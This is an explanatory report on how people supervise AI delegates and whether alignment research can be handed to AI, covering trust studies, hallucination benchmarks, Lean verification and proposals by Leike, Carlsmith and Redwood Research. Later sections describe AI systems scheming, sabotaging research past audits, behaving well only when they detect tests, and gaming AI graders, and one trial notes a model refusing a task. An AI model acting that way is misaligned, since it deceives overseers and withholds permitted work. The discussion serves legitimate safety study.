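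MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI worked best on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Where the AI was stronger, giving people the final decision tended to make results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where an AI system alone was right 73% of the time and human involvement lowered its accuracy. Combinations often fell short when making decisions but showed more promise when creating something, such as a piece of writing.

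In a decision task, a person improves on the AI's accuracy only if they override more of its wrong answers than its right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how hard this is. The AI's advice was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in only 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore made the right decision in at most 64% of cases, and would have done better by accepting all the advice.

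The same experiment tested whether richer advice would help. With richer advice, people followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%), though the second change could be due to chance. Either way, people trusted the advice more without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI is now better than people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, human corrections will lower accuracy more often than they did then. But these experiments mostly asked people for a quick judgement, and a supervisor who can run the code or look up the source has a much better chance of catching an error.

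Unfamiliar errors can even be an advantage if the person and the AI answer separately. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic patient cases. Groups of people and AI systems together were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI made different errors that tended to cancel out. As with crowd workers who make independent mistakes, an answer that both reach separately is more likely to be right. But to answer separately, a supervisor has to do the task herself, which is what she was trying to avoid.

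### People who accept wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was right in the first four conversations for some participants and always wrong for others.

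When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. That difference was not reliable, so participants seem to have learned almost nothing about the assistant from the conversations alone. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

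In another experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

These conditions were harsher than those of most delegation. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, and the questions were so hard that students in an earlier test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. A delegate that makes honest mistakes also won't usually argue for them this persistently. But the finding about feedback applies directly to supervisors. An engineer who learns within minutes that a delegate's fix has failed will soon adjust how closely she checks, whereas if the fault surfaces six months later, she will already have accepted many more fixes.

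People also differ in how they read a delegate's output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using a model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied too much on the model often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. Those who relied on the model less read the task carefully and examined the text in more detail. Careful reading may have protected them, or people who already understood the subject may have found it easier to read carefully.

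An experiment with a coding agent comes closest to the engineer's situation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent wrote correct code on some tasks and faulty code on others, and the faulty code either failed or passed the project's automatic checks. Participants readily recognised the faults that caused a visible failure. They often missed the faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident, much as the developers surveyed earlier reported approving code they didn't fully understand.

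Participants who missed silent faults had often checked something, but their checks were too general to reveal the problem. With the login service, for example, the engineer might log in once with a valid password, which would miss a fault that affects only expired passwords. To catch it, she has to think of testing an expired password, and she is less likely to do so if she didn't write the code. Some participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

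Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking at first, then stopping once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Both reactions are sensible if recent outputs are a good guide to the next one, but a long run of successes on one kind of task may be a poor guide to performance on another.

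### Missing errors because they are rare

As delegates improve, their supervisors see fewer faults, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared among the items people were labelling. The rarer it was, the more often they missed it. In one of the studies, they missed more than half the targets when targets made up 10% of the items.

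Adding more people made this worse, as voting does with crowd workers who are right less than half the time. A company that has three reviewers vote on rare faults could therefore miss more of them than with one reviewer. It would do better to investigate whenever any reviewer objects, though this would produce more false alarms.

The prevalence effect takes away some of the benefit of a better delegate. Suppose the engineer catches 70% of faults when one fix in five is faulty, but only 40% when one in twenty is. Out of 100 fixes, the number of faults falls from 20 to 5, but the number she misses falls only from 6 to 3. If she assumed she would still catch 70%, she would expect to miss only 1.5. Paying reviewers a bonus for accuracy could help keep them alert, but it becomes very expensive when errors are rare.

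### How many answers to check

A supervisor needs to check less if the delegate admits when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests AI models for this by asking factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer. A model with a rate of 100% gave a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right.

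The rates vary widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The table shows what the two extremes mean for a supervisor with 100 questions like those in the test. Argon gets 48% right. The announcement doesn't give Astra's exact accuracy, but Astra ranks above Opus 5.5, which got about 66%, so the table uses that figure. The calculations also assume that wrong answers look just like right ones and that checking a wrong answer always finds and corrects the error.

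| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 48 | 66 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 20 |
| Declined or partly answered | 50 | 14 |
| Checks needed for 95% of answers to be right | 0 | 68 |
| Checks needed for 99% of answers to be right | 38 | 83 |

Astra gives the supervisor 86 answers, and 20 are wrong. To reach the 95% target, she can leave only about 4 wrong. She can't tell which ones are wrong, so she has to check nearly four-fifths of the 86. Argon's 50 answers already meet the target, at about 96% right.

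Argon leaves far more questions unanswered, though. If the supervisor needs all 100 answers, she has to find 50 herself with Argon, while with Astra she has to find 14 and check 68. Astra takes less of her time only if she can check an answer in under about half the time it takes to find one. Checking a fact often takes as long as finding it, and in that case Argon takes less of her time.

These rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes an earlier version of the test, on which Argon's rate was 15% instead of 4% and its accuracy was 50%. With those figures, the supervisor would have to check 36 of its answers to reach 95%. She would be wise to try the model on some of her own questions before relying on any published rate.

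Judging finished work is different from recalling a fact, and the overconfident agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested did it badly. But a supervisor can work with overconfidence if it is consistent. If an agent adds 40 percentage points to every estimate of success, the fixes with the lowest estimates are still the most likely to fail, so she can check those first. She has a bigger problem if the agent is as confident about its failures as about its successes.

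Two delegates with nearly the same success rate can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because it was easier to predict where the second would fail. Over 1,000 tasks, at 20 minutes a review, that difference comes to 32 hours.

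### AI critics and debate

All of this assumes people check without help, but AI may also make checking easier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

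Another approach is to have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models defend opposing answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. A supervisor who can read the work herself would probably gain less from a debate than those judges did. Both experiments used models that are now more than two years old.

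The faults a critic misses can take up more of a supervisor's time than its false alarms. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty fixes and 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 fixes, 20 of them faulty, it flags 16 faulty ones and 8 sound ones. If the engineer reviews only those 24, she saves about 25 hours of checking. But she catches only 70% of the faults she looks at, so she finds about 11 instead of the 14 she would have found by reviewing all 100. Each escaped error takes 900 minutes to deal with, so the extra ones take about 42 hours, which is more than the time she saved.

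If the critic also shows her where the suspected fault is, and this lets her catch 90% of the faults in the flagged fixes, she finds about 14, as many as she would by reading everything, and still saves the 25 hours. A critic that points to the suspected fault can therefore be much more useful than one that only gives a score. But if only 2 of the 100 fixes are faulty, the same critic flags about 11 fixes, of which fewer than 2 are faulty, so she may start ignoring it.

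Help from AI can also spread the AI's own mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, and people most needed help, the gain was 5.3 points and could easily be chance.

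A delegate may also learn to please the critic. Mowshowitz says that Astra seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If delegates learn to do this, a critic's approval would become weaker evidence of quality over time, especially if the critic and the delegate miss the same errors.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can check proofs without depending on anyone's judgement by using Lean. It is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Until recently, translating a research paper into Lean took an expert a lot of work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that AI has made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers this way, and links to instructions for anyone who subscribes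 to a leading model.

A large test of this approach came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error in one manuscript invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

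Three withdrawals out of 722 after one day is encouraging, but mathematicians can't have read much in that time. The Lean code can greatly reduce how much they have to read, because nobody needs to go through a proof's hundreds of steps looking for a slip if a computer has checked it.

Someone still needs to read what the code proves. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as meaningful but reject any attempted proof. The greater danger is a statement that is true and provable but doesn't match the paper's claim.

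This problem isn't rare in OpenAI's collection. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code and says that in about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who saw that the paper came with verified code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

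Reading the statement is usually quick for someone who knows Lean, but some statements rest on many new definitions. Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully, doesn't yet cover everything researchers need. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of that library. For the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that an AI system has now proved in Lean, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena reports no known careful check of all of them, and argues that the best evidence for them is the proof itself, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

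Checking a proof by machine takes some effort too. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the mathematician who tried to check it for Xena, whose computer ran out of memory, had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean also had a bug this year that could have let a false proof through. Even so, machine checking is still faster than reading proofs by hand and misses fewer errors.

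An announcement can also leave it unclear how much a check covers. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says, roughly, that every space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus. In December 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six accompanying manuscripts contain a broader claim, that there are infinitely many counterexamples. Anyone relying on that claim needs evidence beyond the proof of the single counterexample.

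Some people now want to use AI to translate all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the goal but warns that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. A bad definition could cause such damage, because a proof checker will apply it as written in every later proof. The few people able to spot the mistake therefore need time to read the definitions before others build on them.

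## Arguments about handing alignment research to AI

Alignment researchers can seldom rely on a proof checker, because most of their questions are less clear-cut, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it has real power. Several AI companies still plan to hand much of this research to AI systems, and researchers disagree about whether people could supervise it.

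### The companies' plan

In 2022 Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that people build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to help align stronger ones, rather than keep trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He called this system a "minimal viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It would also ease a shortage of skilled people, since a company could get more alignment research by buying more computing power.

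OpenAI adopted the idea the next year, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company would then run it on a vast scale to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years. The team has since collapsed, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic.

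Leike's goal has barely changed; in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that people only need to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of the records of what other models did in tests. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep these tools.

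OpenAI now describes a similar plan. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also do alignment research. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says he wants to work on alignment with this automated researcher. But he believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

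The main reason for the hurry to automate alignment research is that AI also speeds up the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith (2025), who now works at Anthropic, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people may run out of time if only they can do safety research. Carlsmith doesn't think AI companies can count on long pauses in development. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace, though the work it describes covers only failures that existing benchmarks measure.

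### Whether judging research is easier than doing it

Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In his original proposal, he said he found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of a good one. He wondered how good the best of 100 ideas from a future model would be, or the best of a million.

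If he is right, delegation can save time even when the AI usually fails. Suppose a researcher takes a month, or about 160 hours, to produce a good idea and an hour to judge one. By the break-even rule, and ignoring briefing time, delegating saves her time if more than one in 160 of the AI's ideas is good.

This assumes she judges correctly, and small errors matter a lot when good ideas are rare. Suppose one idea in a thousand is sound, and she approves 90% of the sound ones and 1% of the rest. From a million ideas she would approve 900 sound ones and 9,990 unsound ones, so only about 8% of those she approved would be sound. Reading all million ideas at ten minutes each would also take her more than 80 years of full-time work. She would need AI to do most of the sifting, and would have to know how far to trust its judgement.

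### The client who can't judge

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks handing alignment research to AI fails when the people in charge know too little about the subject. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

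Wentworth's client gets into trouble as soon as he asks a question. In one example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. The model is an older kind that simply continues a text in a likely way, so its answer has no particular connection with whether the plan is good. A colleague finds no sign of deception inside the model, and their boss decides to trust the answer. Today's models are trained to answer questions, so this exact mistake is less likely now, but Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler anyway.

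The client also can't choose the right expert. Wentworth quotes the essayist Paul Graham, who argued that people without good taste can't recognise a good designer, even from a portfolio. With AI, the client instead chooses which behaviour to train or prompt. If the people who rate a model's alignment research can't tell expert reasoning from confident nonsense, they will sometimes reward the nonsense.

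Finally, the client often doesn't know that he has failed, so he can't improve the process in the usual way, by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth concludes that iteration can't solve the problem, because asking again only gets the client another answer he can't judge.

He mainly advises researchers to learn more about alignment themselves, especially the hard parts. Even incomplete knowledge helps. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would have been more likely to question the model's answer. Better software could also prevent some mistakes, but its designers would need to know which mistakes to expect.

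Wentworth's problem is very different from the one METR's developers had in early 2025. The developers could judge the AI's output, but doing so took time. Wentworth's client may spend almost no time on supervision because he accepts what he gets, and the errors he misses cause him trouble later. An expert with a weak delegate can also take the task back, which the client can't do because he never knew how to do it.

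Current AI systems can cause both problems in the same project. Over six months at OpenAI, researchers had to step in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning still makes up very little of what the agents write. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, which helps to explain why agents are better at coding than at research judgement. An agent might write a complicated training program in minutes and then draw the wrong conclusion from the results. Its supervisor might lack the expertise to check the code and still have to spend time correcting the conclusion.

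### Outsourcing, validation and small steps

One reply to Wentworth is that people often outsource work they couldn't do themselves, such as surgery or tax returns. But they rarely judge the work alone. Regulators license surgeons, tax authorities audit returns and former clients warn others about bad lawyers. Many failures are also easy to see, such as a repaired tap that still drips. But faulty wiring can work for years before it starts a fire, so many places require an inspection by someone who understands it.

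Some failures in alignment research would be more like the wiring, because a misaligned model may pass every test its developers give it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute say in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers can't safely check whether an advanced AI system is misaligned by putting it in a position to do serious harm and watching what it does. They say researchers must instead rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Success in outsourcing other work is therefore weak evidence that outsourcing alignment research would work, unless independent experts can inspect the research.

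A reviewer replies below Wentworth's essay that the client can be less expert than the person he hires, because understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone with a correct solution to alignment would find it no easier to convince people than someone with a wrong one. Leike similarly argued in 2022 that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI's help, they will also struggle to recognise one that a human wrote.

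Carlsmith points out that people evaluating a colleague's research often have good reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They may have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to examine the research itself more carefully. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so they can't all be judging it well.

Even experts who judge badly can make progress if experiments eventually correct them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Correction can take decades, even in an experimental science. Transformer describes a 2006 Alzheimer's paper, cited thousands of times, that contained clear evidence of fraud and supported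 a theory that guided the field for almost 20 years. The theory was older than the paper and had other support, so the fraud doesn't fully explain the theory's influence.

An AI company may not have much time to validate alignment research. If it wrongly concludes that a model is safe, it may release the model before anyone finds the mistake. Validation is much more useful if the evidence arrives before the company has to act on the research.

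The same reviewer suggests taking one step at a time, thinking hard about each of the AI's proposals and building strong safeguards, though nobody yet knows how to build some of them. Leike also expects a gradual change. He thinks his team will be able to understand what a human-level AI researcher does because alignment is their own field. This is a good answer to Wentworth for now, because the client is an expert.

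Small steps help most when a mistake at one step shows up before the next. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps to judge whether its successor is safe. Suppose each judgement has a 95% chance of being right. The chance of getting through ten generations without an uncorrected mistake is about 60% if nothing reveals the mistakes, and about 90% if tests reveal four-fifths of them in time to fix them. Smaller steps might make each judgement more reliable, but they would also require more judgements.

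### Honest mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong because AI systems could honestly produce convincing research that contains serious mistakes. This could happen even if no system secretly pursues a goal of its own, a behavior called scheming that worries many safety researchers.

Honest mistakes can be harder to notice than bad intentions. Misaligned models today often state their intentions in the reasoning they write out before acting, so a person or program reading that reasoning may catch them. An agent that sincerely overrates its own work leaves no such evidence. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that a model overrating its work is stating "what it actually thinks for that moment". A supervisor who checks only for scheming makes the same mistake as the boss in Wentworth's example, who took a lack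 of deception as a sign that the answer was right.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers might miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people don't spot. AI systems can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested would learn the test's purpose from the filename. AI systems could also produce far more research than people have time to read, and eventually arguments that people can't follow.

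The agents' mistakes may also be related. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, then reads ten papers that all find it isn't. A paper always gets this result if the model is safe and gets it half the time if the model is scheming. If the papers' mistakes are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten papers depend on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, every paper will find the model safe, whether or not it is. Allowing for that possibility, the chance of scheming is about 9%, roughly 90 times as high as before. A supervisor who misses the shared assumption could find no faulty calculations and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

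Leike suggests compensating for poor research judgement by letting models try many things, then having them replicate the most interesting findings many times. This would remove many flukes. But if every copy misunderstands the problem in the same way, replication will repeat the mistake, just as a majority of crowd workers can share a misconception. A reader replying to Leike adds that judgement affects every part of research, including which results an agent plots and which patterns it mentions. Most of these choices probably don't matter, but a supervisor can't always tell which ones do without looking at them.

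Honest mistakes are easier to audit for than sabotage. A scheming AI would try to get its sabotage past whatever checks people use, and Carlsmith thinks missing sabotage would usually do more harm than missing an honest mistake. An honest AI has no reason to behave differently when audited, so careful checks of a random sample should give a fair picture of the rest of its work. The auditors must still be able to recognise the mistakes, and training for approval may have removed the ones they would recognise.

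### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith thinks some alignment research will be much easier to supervise than the rest. The easiest work to evaluate tries to improve a metric, such as how often a model cheats on tests. Ordinary experimental science takes more judgement, because people must decide whether an experiment was useful and how to interpret it. But they can test an interpretation by making predictions and running further experiments, and sometimes by checking the mathematics. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this group and calls it empirical alignment research.

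Conceptual research is harder to evaluate. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where people mostly have to think and argue about a claim without ever seeing the answer. In alignment, conceptual research includes working out how an AI system might become dangerous and combining different kinds of evidence into an overall case that it is safe. People have made progress on conceptual questions but still disagree about them far more than about physics or biology.

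Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical research and use it to help automate conceptual research. People evaluate work by examining it and by considering how it was produced. You might trust a physics textbook because you checked its claims or because you know careful professors wrote it. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments to improve both kinds of evaluation. For example, they could test whether a debate between AI systems helps people judge an argument, or look inside models for signs of cutting corners. People could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research.

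He also finds commercial incentives encouraging, because companies that want AI to do biology or develop better AI will have to solve some of the same evaluation problems. But he warns that this work might come too late, and that mistakes in other fields may be less serious.

This is a better answer to Wentworth than asking the AI to explain itself, because it gives the client a way to learn which explanations to trust. But researchers have to test an evaluation method on questions whose answers they know before using it on those whose answers they don't. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could fail. Developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may only learn to predict their flawed results.

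Breaking a hard question into easier ones also has limits. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average Mechanical Turk workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they split the evaluation into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the research. He is somewhat reassured that people would need to evaluate only research at the level of top human experts, not anything a superintelligence might produce.

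Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test such methods. Researchers could ask non-experts to supervise AI on questions that experts can answer, then see whether a method improves the non-experts' judgements. They could also give models research problems that people solved only after the models' training data ended. Neither test would settle whether a method works on questions that no expert can answer, but a method that failed them would be a poor choice for harder research.

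AI may also be able to do less of the research with little supervision than Carlsmith's division suggests. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts designing measurements as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of current empirical research. An agent can run thousands of experiments to improve a score, but someone has to know that the score measures the right thing. He adds a third category, direct alignment work, for making particular systems safer, for example by auditing their training data.

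Leike is more hopeful because his team already has useful measurements. In one of them, an AI agent tries to provoke a model into bad behaviour and another model judges the result. He calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if AI systems later design the measurements too, a flaw in one measurement could affect all the research that relies on it, much as a bad definition in Lean could affect many later proofs.

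People might keep the conceptual work for themselves. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small share of his team's time. If they take up 5% of a researcher's time, handing over everything else could make her up to 20 times as productive. To exceed that limit, she would have to delegate some of the decisions or spend less time on each. The limit assumes the agents' work needs no checking. If supervision takes another 5% of her original time, the limit falls to 10 times.

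### Learning the task before handing it over

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, has a strict rule that his staff should not delegate a task they don't know how to do themselves, unless they really have to or the task is highly specialised. They don't have to be good at it, and the person they hire may be ten times faster. But they should know enough to set a realistic standard and to take over if the work becomes a bottleneck.

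When a toilet breaks, for instance, Habryka wants the employee to call a plumber, ask what the plumber would do and then make the repair under supervision. The employee can then leave the next repair to a plumber, knowing roughly how long it should take. When Lightcone needed a bankruptcy lawyer, the rule meant hiring one while also drafting a defence with language models to understand the main issues.

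Some readers objected that the rule wastes the benefits of specialisation, since an employee who is good at preparing invoices should do that and leave the plumbing to a plumber. Others doubted that it could work in a large company, or pointed out that doing a job and judging it are different skills. Habryka replied that people overestimate how long it takes to learn the basics. He estimates that fixing four or five plumbing problems takes about two hours in total and teaches someone to handle most common ones. Lightcone once lost ten hours and half of a wooden floor because it hired a bad plumber.

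Learning the task takes time, as training a delegate does, but here the supervisor is the one who learns. She may need several jobs to recover that time, though avoiding one flooded bathroom would make up for it at once. The rule makes less sense for a task that she will delegate only once, that takes years to learn and that an independent expert could check for her.

Habryka's rule fits a lot of alignment research. A researcher who has run experiments herself can hand them to an agent and still recognise a strange result. She may have to keep practising, though, since the students in earlier trials who left their coding to an agent understood less of what it wrote. The rule is much harder to apply to aligning a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to do that. The plan's supporters would have to use Habryka's exception for tasks that people have to delegate. Researchers would then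 get little guidance from his rule beyond learning as much as they can first, which Wentworth also advises.

### Deferring to AI systems altogether

Under Carlsmith's plan, people could still supervise automated research by evaluating the work as it appears and stepping in only when they see a problem. He uses "hand-off" for a later stage, when people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research safe or good.

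Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what would have to be true for deferring to AI to go well. Redwood, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, uses "deferring" to mean having AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, dealing with other dangers and choosing a strategy. It would much prefer more time for safety work, but it thinks deferring may be the best option left if AI is advancing quickly and nobody can slow it down.

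The AI systems must not be scheming, and they must let people correct them or shut them down. They must also do good work on problems whose answers people can't check, and show sound judgement with little or no feedback. They have to keep this up through the equivalent of many years of human work, with perhaps thousands of copies working at once. Redwood thinks the judgement of top human experts would be a reasonable target.

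One objection is that these experts disagree strongly about AI safety, so many of them must be wrong. Redwood replies that the judgement of many thoughtful researchers would probably still be good enough, and that poor choices might make the work several times slower rather than ruin it. This is reasonable if the AI systems can recover from a bad choice. It is less reassuring for a decision such as whether to build a much more powerful successor, because one mistake there could ruin the work.

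The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect. Redwood hopes that good enough systems will make their successors wiser and more trustworthy, and that each generation will do the same for the next. It calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". If the start goes well, which is the most difficult part, Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the systems manage the risks successfully at perhaps over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but doesn't know how hard it would be to get into.

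Redwood recommends deferring to AI systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and are easier to oversee. It expects even these systems to work perhaps 30 times faster than people. People could also defer on some tasks first, for example by letting AI run the research while they keep making the strategic decisions.

Once people defer completely, they no longer check or repair the delegate's work, so they have to do nearly all their supervision beforehand, by testing the delegate itself. Redwood would first look for reasons the tests might mislead, such as a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. It would then test the systems' abilities and alignment, and improve both without simply training the systems to pass. Some of the most important tasks are too risky to try even once, and others would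 be far larger than any test. Redwood expects the testing to be a mess with only a few months to do it, and much easier with a few years.

The alignment researchers whom Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no consensus on how good the model would have to be.

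## Trials of AI systems on alignment research

In 2026, several groups tested AI systems on parts of an alignment researcher's job, but no trial has yet covered all of it. The systems did best on tasks where a computer could score the result, and much worse at deciding what was worth doing.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, separately from how well they write code. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher reads the report but never sees the code, then chooses the next experiment. This repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours have passed.

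The eight tasks included choosing training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also took the Researcher's role, with the same coding agent and the same limits. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard.

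They then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) across seven tasks. It refused to do the eighth. A run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

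Giving everyone the same coding agent makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out part of ordinary research, such as noticing a bug in your own code. The omission doesn't seem to have changed the results much. When Opus 4.8 did the coding itself, it was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts, compared with 0.84 times when it used the separate coding agent.

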